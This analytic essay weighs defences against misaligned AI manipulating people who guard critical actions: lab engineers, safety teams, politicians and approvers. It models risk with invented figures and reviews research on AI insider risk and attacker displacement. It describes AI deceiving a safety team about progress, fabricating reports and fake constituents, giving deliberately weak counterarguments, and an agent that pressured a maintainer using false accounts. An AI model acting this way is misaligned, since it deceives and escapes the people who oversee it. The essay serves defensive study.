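| 60% | 30% | 42% | 54% |
| 90% | 45% | 63% | 81% |

All these numbers are invented. A laboratory could roughly estimate *e* by sending its staff mock requests. The main dispute is about *c*, because it depends on what attackers would do and how much weight we give to different disasters, and no experiment measures either.

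The five laboratory scenarios that Levy and colleagues wrote show how much *c* can vary. Three of them end in an act that a laboratory can list, such as moving the weights. The other two, about the chief executive and the research director, concern strategic decisions. If the five scenarios accounted for all the risk and carried equal shares of it, *c* would be 60 percent. If the chief executive's decision carried half the risk and the other four scenarios shared the rest equally, *c* would be 37.5 percent. The eight researchers in their survey disagreed too much about the ranking for us to know which figure is closer.

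Some ways around a program lower *e* and others lower *c*. If an AI misleads the engineer's manager and he asks her for a copy, the request still reaches her and counts toward *c*, but a program that only monitors her own assistant will miss it, which lowers *e*. The laboratory can fix this by giving her better ways to check requests. If the company abolishes the approval step, the risk no longer passes through her, so *c* falls, and no help the laboratory gives her can fix that.

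### Advisers, families and voters

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a 2026 essay on LessWrong, describes how an AI might manipulate a politician over about a month, through other people and documents as well as its own conversations with him. The AI wants him to believe that his longtime adviser is secretly undermining him. It tells him so, and it has usually been right before. He also hears from his chief of staff that the adviser has hardly been at work. He sees a think tank report, fabricated by an AI, in which the adviser's foreign policy ideas keep failing. Constituents, some of them fake, write in about an issue the adviser told him to ignore. When he asks the AI for the case against its claim, it gives him the weakest arguments it can find.

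The politician's six reports all come from one source, though he thinks they come from six. Suppose he starts out believing there is a 5 percent chance that his adviser is disloyal, and each report is twice as likely to reach him if the adviser is disloyal as if he isn't. Six independent reports should raise his estimate to about 77 percent. If one AI is behind all six, they give him no more evidence than a single report would, and his estimate should rise only to about 10 percent. So his staff could help him most by finding out where each report came from.

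Hackers already go after the people around officials. The Justice Department alleges in its indictment of members of the Chinese hacking group APT31 that they sent more than 10,000 malicious emails to senior US officials and their advisers between about June and September 2018. The targets included the spouses of White House officials and of a senior Justice Department official. When a target was hard to reach, the group turned to family members to gather information, according to ASIS International's *U.S., UK Officials Charge Seven for Computer Intrusions*. Another group, linked to Russia, got into the email of the British member of parliament Stewart McDonald by first breaking into someone else's personal account, he told reporters. CyberScoop quotes his remarks to show how staff and associates can offer an easier way in. These cases show that attackers know who an official's relatives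 and staff are and will approach them, although the attackers were hacking, not trying to change an official's mind. CBS News notes that the APT31 indictment doesn't allege that the hacking furthered a Chinese influence operation. People impersonating senior US officials have also contacted officials' relatives and friends, according to the FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025).

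A commenter on *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* objected that politicians have always had unreliable advisers. The commenter said that technical experts exaggerate the threats in their field and have political biases, and that democracies have survived them. The author replied that a human adviser can seldom influence many decision makers at once, and that the politician still does most of the thinking, whereas an AI that summarizes the politician's documents, advises his colleagues and has a long record of success would have much more reach. The commenter partly accepted this for very capable systems, but thought the essay's title was wrong in that case, because the danger would come from the temptation to defer to a competent AI, whatever its skill at persuasion.

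I think the commenter is right about the mechanism, and it makes the defender's job harder. Training people to recognize manipulation doesn't help much if harm can occur without their encountering any. Another commenter gave an example from Britain in which no AI had tried to persuade the local police chief of anything. Police banned Israeli fans from a soccer match partly because an AI had made up a previous visit by the team, and the chief resigned over it.

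The essay assumes a system that does every remote job better than people and makes AI research 100 times faster, so it is mainly about future AI. Its suggested defenses could start before such a system exists. Governments could avoid giving one AI a large memory shared across departments, have competing models check one another, and have outside researchers publicize cases where a model lies. The author admits that none of these clearly solves the problem.

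Manipulation through other people is less of a worry for the engineer than for a politician, who has no register in which to check whether his adviser is loyal. Whether her husband, her manager or her assistant tells her that the company owns the backup site, she can look it up in the same independent register.

### When a whole organization changes its mind

A perimeter consists of rules, and the organization that wrote them can change them. In the story by Levy and colleagues about a chief executive who cuts safety tests short, the AI influences the safety team as well as the executives and the board chair. For months it tells members of the team that their work is going better than it is. When the chief executive announces the new schedule, some employees grumble, then ask the same AI about it and are reassured. Because nobody breaks a rule or asks for unusual access, an insider-risk program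 would have nothing to report.

A laboratory can partly defend against this by treating any weakening of its own protections as a critical action. For example, abolishing the two-person rule could require a waiting period, notice to the embedded evaluators, and a written justification prepared without AI. The laboratory would then once again have a visible event to guard.

Protecting people with critical access works for preserving rules, because somebody has to delete them. It works much less well for preserving priorities. A company can keep every rule and still give its safety team slightly less money and attention each quarter, without any particular decision looking critical. An outsider could compare the company's safety spending and test results over several years, but that is ordinary institutional oversight and has little to do with protecting individuals.

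### Leaders whom nobody can vet

An elected leader may hold more critical access than anyone else in the country, and a reliability program can't certify elected leaders. The US Constitution sets age, citizenship and residence requirements for presidents but doesn't require a psychological assessment. The Twenty-fifth Amendment lets the vice president and a majority of the cabinet declare a president unable to serve, but it is better suited to a medical incapacity, such as a coma, than to a healthy president who sincerely believes bad advice.

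There are good reasons not to fill this gap. A security official who could suspend a president for trusting an AI too much could effectively overrule the voters, and would also become a valuable target for AI manipulation.

Democracies can limit what a leader can do alone. A law might require a second official to confirm certain orders, or impose a delay on orders that can wait. Staff can verify calls, trace reports to their origin and show him original documents. These measures protect his decisions without requiring anyone to certify him. But a leader can usually replace his staff and ignore a briefing, so the protection is weakest when he is already convinced.

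### Less protected rivals

A laboratory's program covers only its own people. Suppose five companies have equally dangerous models and run equal risks, and one adopts a program that removes 42 percent of its own risk. The total risk falls by 8.4 percent. For the world as a whole, *c* can't be larger than the share of the risk at organizations that have a program.

If the threat is a thief who would accept any of the five models, even 8.4 percent may be too optimistic, because he can steal one of the other four instead. A misaligned assistant can't move to another company so easily. Its approach to one engineer depends on months of useful work at her company, and her counterpart at a rival has never spoken to it. But the rival has its own assistant, which may have similar faults if its developers trained it similarly.

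Rivals' precautions therefore matter more to a program against theft than to one against misalignment. A company that protects its staff from its own model gets most of the benefit even if no other company does the same. To prevent theft, the companies need a common minimum standard that even the least careful of them meets.

### When the gatekeeper is an AI

The proposal assumes that people guard the chokepoints, and this is becoming less true. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, argue that AI models now fit the usual description of an insider because they have authorized access and can do damage with it, whether or not anyone intends it. Three of the four authors work at Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI models. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, has more than 1.3 million users, and the agents those users create may work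 with the department's most sensitive unclassified data. Yet most US insider-risk rules define an insider as "a person" or "personnel", so the programs built on them may not cover a model that does the same work as a person.

Suppose a DNA synthesis company lets a model clear flagged orders and has a human reviewer check one in five. If all the orders are equally risky, training and protecting the reviewer covers at most 20 percent of the risk from those decisions. The other orders can go through without anyone persuading her, because a misaligned model can clear a bad order itself and an outsider can try to persuade the model instead.

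Pistillo and colleagues want the government to extend its insider-risk methods to AI models. The government would test each model under hostile conditions in the setting where it will work, monitor it continuously, and add controls that still hold if the tests and monitoring miss something. It would also decide in advance which behaviors disqualify a model, and revoke the access of any model that shows them.

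Pistillo and colleagues call the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people, which overlooks differences that matter to a defender. Thousands of copies of one model can share a flaw, while thousands of human reviewers are unlikely to give way to the same argument on the same day. But a model is much easier to test. Ruling out even a small success rate takes thousands of failed attempts, which is feasible with a model but impractical with a human reviewer. The result would hold only for attacks like the ones in the test, and a model may behave differently if it notices it is being tested. Pistillo and colleagues also caution that misbehavior in a staged test doesn't mean a model will misbehave in actual use.

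People and models can also fail together. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a comparison of British guidance on human insiders with the safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) of a company called RobotCorp. The reviewers were surprised that the case ignored the AI's possible influence over employees and the chance that it could help a malicious outsider get in. They concluded that a person and an AI can cause harm together without the person knowing it. If one office watches the staff and another watches the models, each may leave harm that involves both to the other.

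### What would a displaced attacker do next?

An attacker who fails at the perimeter may give up or try something else. Criminologists call the second outcome displacement, and the best-known example comes from American airports, which introduced metal detectors in 1973. The economist William Landes found far fewer hijackings over the next three years. Walter Enders and Todd Sandler later looked at other kinds of terrorism too. The University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* reports that Enders found a one-for-one shift into other attacks that take complex planning, such as kidnappings.

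CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention methods, summarizes a review of five studies on airport security. Hijackings fell by about 6 per period, while other attacks rose by about 6.8. The combined change wasn't statistically significant. That doesn't prove the security measures achieved nothing, because a kidnapping and the hijacking of a full airliner each count as one event. The data also end in 1996.

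Other research is more encouraging. *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion* (Hsu and Apel, 2015) covers only terrorist groups that had attacked aviation before the detectors arrived. It reports a mixture of displacement and its opposite, diffusion of benefits, in which attacks also fall in unprotected places. For ordinary crime, *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviews 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder to commit. A later version of the review (Guerette and Bowers, 2017) reports displacement in 26 percent of 574 observations and diffusion in 27 percent. When crime did move, the increase elsewhere was usually smaller than the reduction the measure had achieved.

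If a share *d* of the risk stopped by the program reappears elsewhere, the program removes only *c* × *e* × (1 − *d*). With the earlier figures, it removes 31.5 percent if *d* is 25 percent, and nothing if *d* is 100 percent.

An AI system seems more likely to behave like the determined terrorists than like the burglars. Many burglars act only when they see an opportunity. In July 2026, an agent pressured an open-source maintainer, which AISI attributes partly to the agent's persistence in looking for a way to complete a hard task. An AI can also try several routes at once with little effort, whereas a terrorist group that switches from hijacking to kidnapping has to find new people and learn new methods. This suggests a high *d*, although nobody has measured it for AI.

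The perimeter can still help if the attacker's next route takes longer or attracts more attention.

| Next route | Slower than persuading the engineer? | Easier to see? |
|---|---|---|
| Her manager or a relative | A little | Yes, if the request still reaches her and she checks it |
| The whole company's beliefs | Yes, by months | Only if someone compares many conversations |
| Voters | Yes, by months or years | The campaign is public, but its source may not be |
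| A less protected rival | Probably not | Not to the first company |
| A flaw in the software | Possibly faster | Only to technical monitoring |
| An AI agent that approves requests | Probably faster | Only if someone reads its log |

The July incident shows how a detour can give an attacker away. The agent left behind false accounts, emails and edited comments, but AISI's security team was finally alerted by traffic through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team noticed it through general monitoring not designed for the test, and stopped all the runs within an hour. By then, the unauthorized activity had gone on for about three days. That was soon enough to stop an attack that still needed the maintainer's approval, but it would be too late to stop the theft of a model that takes a day to send.

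The last three rows of the table are the most worrying, because a laboratory that protects its approvers well but neglects its software and agents may push an attacker toward a route that is faster and harder to detect.

### The few or the many?

The argument for protecting the few first is that it takes little effort. A laboratory can identify the handful of people who can move its weights, require a second approval and a day's delay, and finish within months, without a new law or anyone else's cooperation. Public education takes years, and weights stolen in the meantime can't be recovered. Dassanayake and colleagues add that laboratories have neglected the manipulation of their own staff, and that such attacks are therefore likely to succeed without new defenses. The first improvements to a neglected problem are often the easiest. This argument is very strong for actions that meet the four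 conditions, but it barely applies to the others, which may carry most of the risk.

People who would start with broad resilience can cite the July 2026 incident, because neither the maintainer nor Sinan Can Demir, who warned him, was on anybody's list of critical people. After the incident, AISI advised organizations of every kind to get basic cybersecurity right and be careful with code from outsiders. Levy and colleagues are mostly concerned with a few laboratory employees, but they also suggest that developers may do better to deploy cheap safeguards widely than to estimate the risk in every scenario first.

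Another advantage of a broad measure is that nobody needs to know *c* to use it. If it reduces every kind of manipulation risk by a share *b*, a program for the few does better only if *c* is greater than *b*/*e*. With *b* at 20 percent and *e* at 70 percent, *c* would have to be above about 29 percent. But a broad measure has to be very good to protect a chokepoint. A warning that halves everyone's chance of giving way would be very effective against a campaign to move public opinion, but disappointing where an attacker needs only one of 50 approvers.

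Others would protect both the gatekeepers and the public, because officials depend on what the public believes. A law that requires two people to approve a transfer of weights lasts only as long as legislators support it. An AI that persuaded enough voters that such laws were pointless could remove the perimeter without deceiving any gatekeepers. But a well-informed public can't stop an engineer who is manipulated into approving a copy of the weights that should be refused.

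If the two kinds of defense work independently, the remaining risk is (1 − *b*)(1 − *ce*). With the same invented figures, about 46 percent of the risk remains, compared with 58 percent with the program alone and 80 percent with the broad measure alone.

Even when money is short, protecting both people with critical access and the wider public is less of a trade-off than it looks, because different organizations would pay for each. An AI company can change who approves its transfers but can do little about what voters believe, while schools, broadcasters and election authorities are in the opposite position. The two efforts would mainly compete for the few people who understand AI persuasion well. I would ask those people to start by protecting the actions that nobody can undo, because a few weeks of their time could make a difference there, and then to spend much longer on the advisers,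 rules and AI agents that a list of people with critical access leaves out.
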